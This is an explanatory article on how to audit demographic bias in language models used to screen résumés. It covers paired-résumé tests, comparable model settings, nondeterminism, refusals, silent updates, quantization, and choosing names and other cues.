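# Comparing demographic bias across proprietary and open-weight language models used to screen résumés

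## How language models screen résumés and what counts as bias

Résumé screening is the stage of hiring in which an employer decides which applicants to consider further. Employers and their software vendors now use large language models, programs that process and produce text, like the ones behind ChatGPT, for part of this work. A résumé screener is a language model, with its prompt and settings, that scores, accepts, rejects or ranks job applicants from their résumés.

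An employer can choose among dozens of language models to screen résumés. Any of them might return a different answer when a name or another detail in the résumé points to a different race, gender or disability, and the size of the difference might vary from model to model. Social scientists devised the method for testing this before these models existed, to detect discrimination by human employers.

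### From application to decision

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, built a simple screener and ran it on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. For each applicant they assembled a prompt, meaning the text that a model receives as input. It held the job requirements, the résumé, a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers, and instructions. The instructions asked for a prose summary of the applicant's qualifications, then for ratings from 1 to 5 of experience, professionalism and fit, and for an overall recommendation on a scale from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". The researchers turned that overall number into a decision by picking a cut-off. With a cut-off of 4, everyone with a 4 or a 5 goes through. (The district itself, as far as they knew, used no algorithm;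 this was a demonstration.)

Other screeners differ in their prompts and in the kind of answer the model is told to give. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) gives the model a persona, a list of criteria and a few example résumés before the one it must score. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told each model it was an HR hiring manager and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone screen. In one prompt from *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), the model is given a job description and two résumés and is told to answer "first" or "second", or to abstain if the two are equally qualified. A model can also rank a whole list of applicants.

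Once a model has scored a résumé, a recruiter may read the score alongside the résumé and overrule it, or software may automatically reject every applicant below a cut-off before a person looks. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reported a lawsuit over automatic rejection in which the plaintiff alleges that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him.

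The model is only one part of the system that screens an applicant. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Two employers who license the same model but write different prompts or choose different cut-offs are running different screeners, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

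Some systems order résumés without ever asking a language model for a judgment. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe a ranking system of this type. A language model has a clerical role in it, rewriting each résumé and job description into a standard format with fields for role, skills, education and so on. A second, smaller model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts of similar meaning. The system then ranks applicants by the cosine similarity between the résumé's list $r$ and the job description's list $j$:

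$$s(r,j)=\frac{r\cdot j}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert j\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. This method uses no prompt about whether to hire anyone and produces no explanation for the result.

The two approaches also work in sequence. Embeddings can sort tens of thousands of résumés with little computation, but they give the employer little control over the criteria. A language model can apply stated criteria and generate explanations, but it needs much more computation per résumé. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore retrieves the 20 closest résumés by embedding and has a language model re-rank only those. The résumés average about 1,240 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so twenty are too long to process at once. The model orders a few at a time, from the bottom of the list up, and the best version of the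 system repeats the pass once. The résumé in 21st place never reaches the language model, so an auditor who tests only that model for bias cannot detect unfair treatment at the retrieval stage.

### Kinds of model and how developers train them

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions, that it learns in training and uses to produce its output. The developer of a proprietary model, such as GPT-5, keeps the weights private, and outsiders can use the model only through an interface the developer controls. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 or Google's Gemma 3, but its training data usually stay unpublished. A fully open model also includes its training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

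Bengio and colleagues note that people still disagree about which components a developer must release for a model to count as "open-source". Papers on hiring often use the term for any model with downloadable weights, so an auditor cannot tell from the label alone whether the training data are public.

The difference between proprietary and open-weight models matters most when tracing where a bias came from, which requires a copy of the model from before the suspected stage of training and another from after it. Outsiders can use only the finished version of a proprietary model. Open weights may not be enough either. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model has no released base version to compare with. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside language models, included the OLMo and Apertus families because their training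 data are known and their developers had published checkpoints after each stage.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model processes a large body of text and learns to continue it one token at a time. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the main run covered about 5.5 trillion tokens, and the whole phase took roughly 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised processors. The resulting pre-trained model, or base model, has learned grammar, facts and many associations between words, which may include links between names and occupations. It has had little training in following users' instructions, so if given a job description and a résumé, it might continue writing the résumé instead of assessing it.

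Post-training turns the base model into something an employer can use. Developers commonly start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and good responses. They may then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs. For Olmo 3, these steps took about nine days. Many papers call this phase alignment because developers also use it to teach the model to follow chosen norms. It produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in nearly every screener. Gaebler and colleagues regard alignment as the key step in avoiding the overtly discriminatory output of unaligned models, but warn that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. Developers can also make several models from one base model. Ettinger and colleagues made three kinds from theirs: one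 that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and an experimental series that skips supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

### The paired-résumé test

A paired-résumé test, which economists call a correspondence experiment, changes only what signals an applicant's demographic group and compares the decisions. It addresses a problem with ordinary employment data, where employers see more about applicants than researchers do. If Black applicants in a survey get fewer offers than White applicants with the same schooling, the cause could be discrimination or something employers saw that the survey missed. Researchers had tried sending matched pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew the study's purpose, which may have affected their behaviour. Résumés avoid both problems. British researchers were already using written applications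 this way around 1970.

In the most influential version, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They typically sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One stronger and one weaker résumé, chosen at random, had distinctively Black names, and the other two had distinctively White names. The researchers picked the names from Massachusetts birth records and checked that people in public places in Chicago associated each one with the intended race. They then counted the employers who called or wrote back to offer an interview.

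Of the 2,435 résumés with White names, 9.65 percent drew a callback, compared with 6.45 percent of the 2,435 with Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, only they can plausibly explain the gap of 3.20 percentage points. Two details of the result matter for tests of language models. First, few employers produced the gap. In 88 percent of advertisements the two groups fared equally, mostly because nobody got a call. The whole gap comes from the other 12 percent, where employers who favoured White names outnumbered those who favoured Black names by more than two to one. Second, the gap grew with the quality of the résumé, from 2.3 points among the weaker ones to 4.1 among the stronger, so an auditor who tests only weak résumés could understate a problem.

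Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale. They sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each of 108 very large companies, with each company's vacancies all in different counties. They planned to send each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one Black name and one White name in each pair. In all, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the White-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9 percent of the Black contact rate. The gap varied considerably by company, and the most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

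White names brought 50 percent more callbacks in the first experiment and 9 percent more in the second, but the gaps in percentage points are closer, at 3.2 and 2.1. The relative figures differ mostly because employers in the second experiment contacted applicants at nearly three times the rate. Gao and colleagues give the gap in that second experiment, from 2022, as 1.6 points, which they describe as a within-employer figure, while the original article's main estimate is 2.1. In their own audit, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had a gap of 2.12 points, which they describe as larger than the human one, though it is about the same as the original article's estimate.

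The test can be stricter with a language model than it was with people. An employer who received one résumé twice under two names would notice, so the economists had to send different résumés and rely on random assignment to even out the differences. A model that keeps no memory between requests can receive the same résumé repeatedly. Gao and colleagues used pairs of résumés that are identical except for the first and last name. If the model's two answers differ, the cause is the name or randomness in the output, and repeating the test can separate the two.

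### Two meanings of bias

A paired-résumé test measures whether a screener treats otherwise identical applicants differently based on their demographic group. People also use "bias" to mean that a screener selects real applicants from one group at a higher rate than those from another. US regulators check for this second kind of bias with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags a group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A screener can pass the paired-résumé test and still fail the four-fifths rule, or the reverse.

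Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants apply to a warehouse that is trying out two screeners.

Screener A rejects any résumé with more than six months out of work and accepts all others. Among 100 White and 100 Black applicants, 40 of the White applicants and 60 of the Black applicants have such a break, so A accepts 60 White applicants and 40 Black ones. An auditor then submits all 200 résumés twice, once under a White name and once under a Black name, and A accepts the same 100 résumés each time.

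Screener B scores skills out of 100, subtracts five points if the name is distinctively Black, and accepts anyone with 70 or more. On skills alone, 50 White and 60 Black applicants would reach 70, including ten in each group who score between 70 and 74. The deduction puts ten Black applicants below 70, so B accepts 50 applicants from each group. But in the auditor's paired test, B accepts 110 of the 200 résumés under White names and 90 under Black names.

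| | Real applicants accepted (White / Black) | Same résumés accepted (White name / Black name) |
|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 60% / 40% | 50% / 50% |
| Screener B | 50% / 50% | 55% / 45% |

The selection rates show a disparity only for A, and the paired test shows one only for B, which penalizes applicants for their names. An audit that used just one of these measures would therefore clear one of the models. Whether A is unfair depends on whether a break in employment predicts how well someone does warehouse work, which neither measure tests.

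Gaebler and colleagues studied a real counterpart to Screener A. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from their teaching applications, the differences in selection rates hardly changed. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender from the redacted text well above chance. A screener that never receives names would pass a test that swaps them, but this would offer little reassurance. Selection rates are also an imperfect measure, because they reflect both the screener's behaviour and the make-up of the applicant pool. In the same data, Black applicants did better than White applicants at a cut-off of 5, worse at 4 and about the same at 3. The estimates were imprecise, and the researchers could not rule out that some groups were better qualified.

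The paired test is practical for comparing models because every model can receive the same résumés, and nobody needs to know which applicants deserved the job. Its results are usually summarised as the callback gap, which is the acceptance rate of White applicants minus that of Black applicants, or of male applicants minus that of female applicants, in percentage points. A positive gap means White or male applicants were accepted more often. The two field experiments found racial gaps of +3.2 and +2.1, and Screener B has a gap of +10. Gao and colleagues follow this convention, but Gaebler and colleagues plot differences with the opposite sign, so comparing studies requires checking which convention each one uses.

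A gap in either direction is unequal treatment. A screener with a gap of −3 rejects some White applicants it would have accepted under another name, and a screener with a gap of +3 does the same to Black applicants. Gao and colleagues write that a screener favouring either group "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment". Names can still affect decisions when the average gap is zero. Kline and colleagues found almost no difference between men and women on average, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women by similar amounts. A single screener could likewise prefer men for one job and women for another, and have an overall gap of zero.

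## Choosing the models and making their settings comparable

A callback gap describes only the model tested and the way it was run. An auditor comparing gaps across models has to choose the models carefully and run them under settings as similar as the providers allow. Otherwise, the difference between two gaps may come from something the auditor didn't mean to test.

### Why a convenient sample misleads

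The easiest models to test are well-known proprietary ones available through an interface and open-weight ones small enough to run on a single machine. In such a sample, the proprietary models are mostly large and recent and the open-weight ones are mostly small, so comparing the two groups also compares sizes, release dates and companies.

Take an invented audit of four large proprietary models from 2026 and four open-weight models from 2024, each with 7 billion weights. The proprietary models have an average callback gap of −0.4 points. The open-weight models average −2.5, so they favour Black applicants more strongly, and the auditor is tempted to report that openness goes with bias. Two more open-weight models change the picture:

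| Models | Size | Released | Average callback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four proprietary | Large | 2026 | −0.4 |
| Four open-weight | 7 billion | 2024 | −2.5 |
| One open-weight, added | Large | 2026 | −0.5 |
| One open-weight, added | 7 billion | 2026 | −0.6 |

The large open-weight model behaves like the large proprietary ones, so openness is probably not the cause. The 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 does too, so size is also an unlikely cause. The remaining difference is release date, which reflects whatever developers changed between 2024 and 2026. But a single added model might be unusual, so a real audit needs several models in each row, from more than one company. If one developer had made all four of the 2024 models, the −2.5 might only reflect that developer's training choices.

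Even Gao and colleagues' broad panel has this problem. It includes fourteen proprietary and open-weight models, but the only one from 2023 is proprietary, and the smallest one of known size, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, is open-weight. The panel does allow a useful comparison within companies, because it includes a proprietary and an open-weight model from each of OpenAI and Google, though the models in each pair were released seven to nine months apart. Matching on size is harder because developers seldom publish it for proprietary models, and labels such as "mini" or "flash" are only a rough guide.

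Auditors need to check release dates against the developer's announcements, because papers can list them wrongly. Gao and colleagues list Claude Haiku 4.5 under October 2024, a year before Anthropic released it. Auditors also can't assume that newer models are less biased. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) measured bias in the fictional people that five generations of OpenAI models invented. Bias fell on most measures from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

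The most closely matched models available are a pre-trained model and the instruction-tuned model made from it, which share a size, a developer and pre-training data. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) used ten such pairs, all open-weight, to isolate the effect of post-training. The names within a pair do not always match. For example, the pre-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B is called Llama 3.1 70B.

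### Settings to fix and record

A model's name often doesn't identify the exact version. Providers offer aliases, which they redirect to newer models over time, and snapshots, which are dated versions that should stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that one alias, deepseek-chat, had passed through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An auditor should request a snapshot, save the date and the returned model name with every answer, and watch the provider's changelog. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, points out that Google disclosed this in the changelog but not in the model's responses.

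A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. Chat products usually add a hidden one, so an audit through a chat window tests an unknown prompt along with the model. An auditor using a developer interface can give every model the same system prompt, although the provider's filters may still alter the answers. These filters can differ by host. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service, by default, applies a content filter that OpenAI's own interface lacks.

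Temperature controls how much chance enters the answer. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. As the temperature $T$ falls, the highest-scoring token becomes more likely, and at zero the software always picks it.

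Many recent models produce reasoning before they answer, which the auditor can sometimes switch off. If the output limit, which caps how much text a model may produce, is too low, a reasoning model can reach it before making a decision. The limit also determines whether the model has room to explain its decision. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with and without a requested explanation and found that asking for one may amplify bias.

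Published audits handle these settings differently. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage and matched their settings closely. Wang and colleagues left every model on its defaults.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vohra and Ravikiran | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 0 | Default |
| Reasoning | Off for the GPT-5 family | Off, except in Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default |
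| Required answer | Yes or no | Whole numbers | 1 or 2 |
| Unreadable answers | Excluded | One retry, after which 0.4% remained | Retried; one pre-trained model dropped |

Settings often cannot be matched exactly across models. Google's interface did not allow reasoning to be turned off for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Vohra and Ravikiran ran it at the lowest reasoning setting, where it still produced an average of 327 reasoning tokens per request. Facchini could set a temperature for some models but not for Claude Fable 5.1. Such differences can affect measured bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with reasoning on, a small advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points on a five-point scale. The rerun was exploratory and both estimates are imprecise, but the change is about as large as the effect under study.

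Matched settings make comparisons between models fairer, while default settings may be closer to what employers use. An auditor with the budget should test both. If the budget allows only one and the purpose is to choose a product, the auditor should use the employer's settings.

### Why temperature zero still varies

Gao and colleagues describe their models' decisions at temperature zero as deterministic. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* warns that temperature zero does not make decisions deterministic, and the engineering evidence supports this warning.

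Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software groups its sums. The same résumé can therefore get slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the type and number of processors also affect the results.

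Such small differences change a one-word answer only when "yes" and "no" have nearly equal scores. Those borderline résumés are also the most likely to produce discordant pairs, the only pairs that affect the result of a paired test. Random flips should affect both groups about equally, so they add noise rather than a gap between groups, but they can make a model look more sensitive to names than it is. Submitting the same few hundred requests several times shows how often answers change when the input does not. With open weights, an auditor can also remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes model-serving software that gives exactly repeatable output, with some loss of speed.

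### Refusals and unreadable answers

A model may refuse to judge an applicant, or give a reply the auditor's software cannot read. Dropping these cases is safe only if they are unrelated to the applicant's group and to the decision the model would have made.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 résumés under White names and accepts 500. Under Black names it accepts 470, rejects 470 and gives no usable answer to 60. If the auditor drops the 60, both acceptance rates are 50 percent and there is no gap. If the employer's software treats no answer as a rejection, the gap is 3 points in favor of White names. If the model had answered and accepted all 60, the gap would have been 3 points in favor of Black names. This six-point range is larger than most of the gaps that auditors are trying to detect. If 0.4 percent of answers were missing in both groups, the rate in Vohra and Ravikiran, the missing answers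 could move the gap by at most 0.4 points in either direction.

Missing answers cluster in practice. Of Facchini's 248,400 responses, 251 broke the required format, and in one model's run these were concentrated among founders with minority names and less prestigious universities. Facchini recovered all 251 by using a fixed rule to read the malformed replies. Excluding them would have barely changed the results, but only because there were so few.

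Auditors can also exclude cases before the test begins. Wang and colleagues left out applicants without a high-school diploma in case models mistook them for minors and refused to answer. They also dropped one pre-trained model that needed too many retries. A comparison should report the number of unusable answers for each model and group, and show the gap between groups both with those answers excluded and with them counted as rejections.

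### What happens to a proprietary model after the audit

A provider can change or withdraw a proprietary model, and then nobody can repeat the test. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, only one was still available under the same name and through the same service. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a retirement, although both had promised six in their published policies. An auditor should read the terms of service, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers either restrict benchmarking or have clauses on competing products that could cover it.

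The surviving model's behaviour seems to have changed even though it was a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1. Facchini asked it how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university, and repeated the test a year later with an identical prompt. The nine effects of gender, origin and education, tested jointly, differed between the two years (p = 0.005). French names had an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations over White American names in 2025, but this had disappeared a year later. A further run five weeks later showed no detectable change. The evidence that any one effect changed is weaker, because no individual change survived correction for multiple tests when the analysis treated the 36 founder names as the units of evidence.

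*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a sharper change in behavior, in a task unrelated to demographics. A GPT-4o snapshot produced a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and no effect in eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, meaning an undisclosed change to the model or its surrounding system. These two cases make silent changes a concern, but neither involved résumés, and outsiders cannot see what the provider did.

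### Open weights and their many copies

An auditor can keep a copy of an open-weight model and rerun the same test years later. The auditor can also see the full probabilities behind each answer. If a Black name lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.62, the model still answers "yes" at temperature zero, and a test that records only answers would miss the change.

The employer may not run the same copy of the model that the auditor tested. Many users quantize a model to fit it on cheaper hardware, storing each weight in fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16. Others rent the model from a hosting company. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, disclosed the numerical precision it used.

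Compressing a model changes some of its individual answers. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with 50 compressed versions on 13 general tests of bias. Up to 21 percent of answers switched between biased and unbiased even where the average score did not change significantly. Uncertain answers switched most. About 2 percent of average scores changed significantly in the 8-bit versions, compared with 9 to 13 percent for the 4-bit methods. Compression also changed how the models ranked, and on one test a small Qwen model moved from fifth least biased to first.

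It is less clear whether compression makes models more biased on average. Hua and colleagues found changes in both directions that roughly cancelled out. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found slightly more unfair decisions in generated text and more failures to answer. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), models compressed to 4 bits showed new biases on between 2.5 and 5.6 percent of test items, while a standard measure of text prediction worsened by less than 3 percent. An employer who checks only general quality after compressing a model could therefore miss new biases. None of these experiments used résumés, so they are a reason to retest a compressed screener but not a basis for predicting its callback gap.

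Employers can also fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on their own data. Very little evidence shows how this affects a screener's bias. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models at Work*, fine-tuned a hiring model, but they used it to rewrite job advertisements to reach more diverse candidates, not to screen résumés. Until someone tests the effect directly, an audit of the original weights should not count as an audit of a fine-tuned copy.

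### Should researchers study closed models at all?

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, argue that closed models are unsuitable for most scientific comparisons and advise researchers to use open-weight models wherever possible. A result from a closed model may not hold for the next version under the same name, and the behaviour may come from a hidden prompt or filter instead of the language model. The provider also withholds information that many tests need, such as full probabilities.

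Applicants face the products employers buy, and a study of open-weight models cannot show whether those products are biased. Michaelov and colleagues largely accept this objection. They consider closed systems appropriate for research on possible harms, where even one demonstrated case matters, and they acknowledge that researchers could in principle compare whole commercial products if the versions were stable.

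Their objections apply most strongly to claims about what causes a gap. An employer needs to know about a +3-point gap in a proprietary screener whether the model or a hidden filter is responsible, but the auditor cannot say that the model's training caused it. Old results still have some value, because the direction of a bias may persist across model versions more than its size does. In Facchini's study, female founders had an advantage in all sixteen runs, across five providers and thirteen months, though its size ranged from 0.07 to 0.54 standard deviations.

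An auditor who retests a proprietary model can include a frozen open-weight model in both rounds as a control. If only the proprietary model's results change, the auditor's own software is unlikely to be the cause.

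## Writing the résumés and signalling the applicant's group

After choosing the models and settings, the auditor writes the résumés and decides how they will signal each applicant's group. Badly chosen résumés can hide a gap between groups. Most signals, or demographic cues, also carry other information, which affects what a gap means.

### The base résumé

Both members of a pair share a base résumé, which should contain no sign of race, gender or disability. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested how models make decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients. Their short profiles left out names, pronouns, ages, locations and any employer or school that might hint at the person's group. They searched the text for gendered and age-related words and checked each hit by hand, including "40-year-old", which described a parking structure.

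The applicant should also be a borderline case, because a cue can't change the decision on someone the model would accept or reject regardless. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, each meeting all the mandatory requirements and 80 to 90 percent of the desirable ones. Most of their nine models shortlisted every applicant, so those models' yes-or-no decisions could not have revealed a gap. Tan and colleagues instead wrote candidates who had slightly too little experience and lacked one secondary skill. Models differ in how strict they are, so an auditor should include applicants of varying strength and run a small pilot to check that each model accepts some and rejects others.

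### Names

Auditors usually signal an applicant's group with a name because real résumés have names and an auditor can swap them without changing anything else. But names also suggest social class. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) used five surveys to study how people perceive names. Respondents placed Black people in a lower social class than White people even when the researchers stated the person's education. Giving both applicants the same degree therefore doesn't remove the difference in perceived class.

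Models vary in how strongly they link names to class. Morla and colleagues showed 30 names, without profiles, to four models and ten volunteers. All the models and volunteers identified the intended race every time. The volunteers rated Black names as lower status in 56 percent of cases, while one model did so in 93 percent and a Qwen model never did. No volunteer or model rated a White name as lower status. If the model with the 93 percent rate had a larger callback gap than the Qwen model, class associations could be the reason. The volunteers also read Hispanic names as foreign-born 95 percent of the time, so a gap for those names may partly reflect assumptions about immigration.

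Researchers disagree about how much it matters that distinctive names can signal class as well as race. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola use an audit with many aliases and detailed public records to defend such names as a signal of race. How much class matters also depends on the purpose of the test. An employer checking whether a screener disadvantages applicants called Lakisha or Jamal can use those names as they are, since real applicants have them, but a researcher who wants to attribute the gap to race alone has to account for class.

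Researchers can choose names that people associate with different races but similar backgrounds. *Validated Names Selection*, an online tool, lists the race, income, education and citizenship that survey respondents perceived for each name. But matching names by background can weaken the racial signal. In a survey experiment by the sociologist Gaddis, people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. Jalen and Nia are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers.

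Researchers can also vary race and class separately. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) develops this approach for audits in general. Each résumé would have four versions, combining a White or Black name with a sign of a richer or poorer background. If the racial gap is about the same for both backgrounds, class is less likely to explain it.

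An auditor also needs enough names that no single one has too much influence on the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. It gave men and women in each racial group the same surnames, so that only the first name signalled gender.

### Stating the group outright

A line on the résumé that states the applicant's group, such as "Black woman", is the clearest cue and adds little other information. But applicants seldom describe themselves this way, so a model may react to the unusual line as well as to the group. Both résumés in a pair should therefore include such a line, with only the group changed.

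Names don't signal disability, so the résumé has to state it or hint at it. If one applicant mentions a disability and the other mentions nothing, the pair differs in disclosure as well as disability. In a fairer pair, both applicants might list the same volunteer role, one at a charity run by deaf people and the other at a charity of similar size and standing. The auditor should pick jobs whose main tasks the disability doesn't affect, because otherwise a rejection could reflect a judgment about whether the applicant can do the work. Different disabilities also need separate tests, since a result for deaf applicants is weak evidence about applicants with depression.

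### Languages, clubs and hobbies

Removing names and stated attributes leaves many indirect signs of an applicant's group. Webster (2025) recounts in *Fairness Is Not Enough* that Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club.

Tan and colleagues signalled each applicant's ethnicity and gender through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore, had a model write one neutral résumé for each, and then made versions with an added section listing these details. One version for an Indian woman listed English and Tamil, classical Indian dance, and sewing traditional outfits. One for a Chinese man listed English and Mandarin, a robotics club, and building custom PCs. With four ethnicities, two genders and five versions of each combination,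 every job had 40 marked résumés and one neutral one, or 4,100 in total.

The researchers then asked models to infer each applicant's ethnicity and gender. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications. With all the markers present, the models scored at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for gender. To find out which markers mattered, the researchers removed them one category at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

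| Information on the résumé | Ethnicity (F1) | Gender (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No markers | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages only | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four, including hobbies | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity but not gender, which the model inferred from the other three categories together. Thirty-two volunteers, most of them Chinese Singaporeans, could also identify both from the markers, with scores of 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender when all markers were present.

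These cues can also signal real skills. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a screener might reasonably prefer a member of a robotics club for a technical job. They reran part of the test on four models with only the language line added. In all four, the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often against the neutral résumé. The difference in win rate between the best- and worst-treated language groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points.

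Languages are also skills, though. Mandarin may help in a Singapore job even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. Every Caucasian version also listed three languages, while most of the others listed two. Researchers need to balance such details carefully. If one applicant captains a rugby team, the other should hold an equally senior role in an activity equally relevant to the job.

Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so they never tested the other markers alone. Chen and Xiao point this out and test such markers in their own experiment. They gave every résumé the same language line, "English (Professional proficiency)", and changed only the descriptions of community involvement, activities and interests. These descriptions suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit, moderate or subtle cues. Each of the 20 base résumés had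 one unmarked version and two wordings for each combination of background and cue strength, making 620 résumés in total.

The nine open-weight models identified the intended background at an average rate of 0.757, so deleting the language field doesn't make the résumés anonymous. The two experiments are compatible because languages can be enough to reveal ethnicity without being necessary.

### Why one cue is not enough

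Two cues for the same group can lead an auditor to opposite conclusions. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared three models' answers to Black and White users seeking advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, African American English or earlier conversations, and compared the answers separately for each model and kind of advice.

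In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue showed a clear advantage for Black users and another a clear advantage for White users. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with most cues about the direction of the gap 32 percent of the time. Different lists of names gave very similar results, so adding more names is no substitute for adding another kind of cue.

The experiment didn't involve résumés, and some of its cues, such as dialect, are unlikely to appear in one. Still, it is a good reason for a hiring audit to test at least two kinds of cue and report each separately, since gaps in opposite directions would cancel out in an average.

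### Checking that each model recognises the cue

A model can look fair because it missed the cue to the applicant's group. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, all the models identified the applicant's background every time when the cue was explicit. With subtle cues, the models' rates ranged from 0.086 to 0.690. The lowest rate is below the 0.2 expected from random guessing among five groups, so that model must often have picked the wrong group or declined to choose.

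Suppose two models both accept minority applicants 10 percentage points less often whenever they recognise the group, and treat everyone equally otherwise. If $r$ is the share of résumés on which a model recognises the cue and $d$ is its gap on those résumés, then

$$\text{measured gap}=r\times d$$

If two models both had a gap of 10 points with explicit cues, one that recognised 69 percent of the subtle cues would have a gap of 6.9 points with those cues, and one that recognised 8.6 percent would have a gap of about 0.9. The second would look almost eight times fairer. Its small gap is accurate for applicants whose résumés contain only subtle cues, but it would be wrong to assume that the model treats other applicants as evenly.

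Every audit should therefore include a recognition check for each model. The auditor submits the same résumés used in the hiring test and asks the model which group the applicant probably belongs to, with "cannot determine" as an option. The question should go in a separate request so that asking about race or gender doesn't influence the hiring decision.

The check should use the whole résumé, because a model may recognise the group a name signals when it sees the name alone but not in context. The models that Morla and colleagues tested identified race from isolated full names every time. When Tonneau and colleagues put first names above a request for advice, GPT-5.2 identified Black users in only 9 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the list of names. The two studies differ in other ways too, so context may not be the only reason for the gap.

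The auditor should also include résumés with no cue. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, two of the models, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, labelled nearly all users without a cue as White. Such a model would seem to recognise White applicants almost perfectly even if it ignored the cue.

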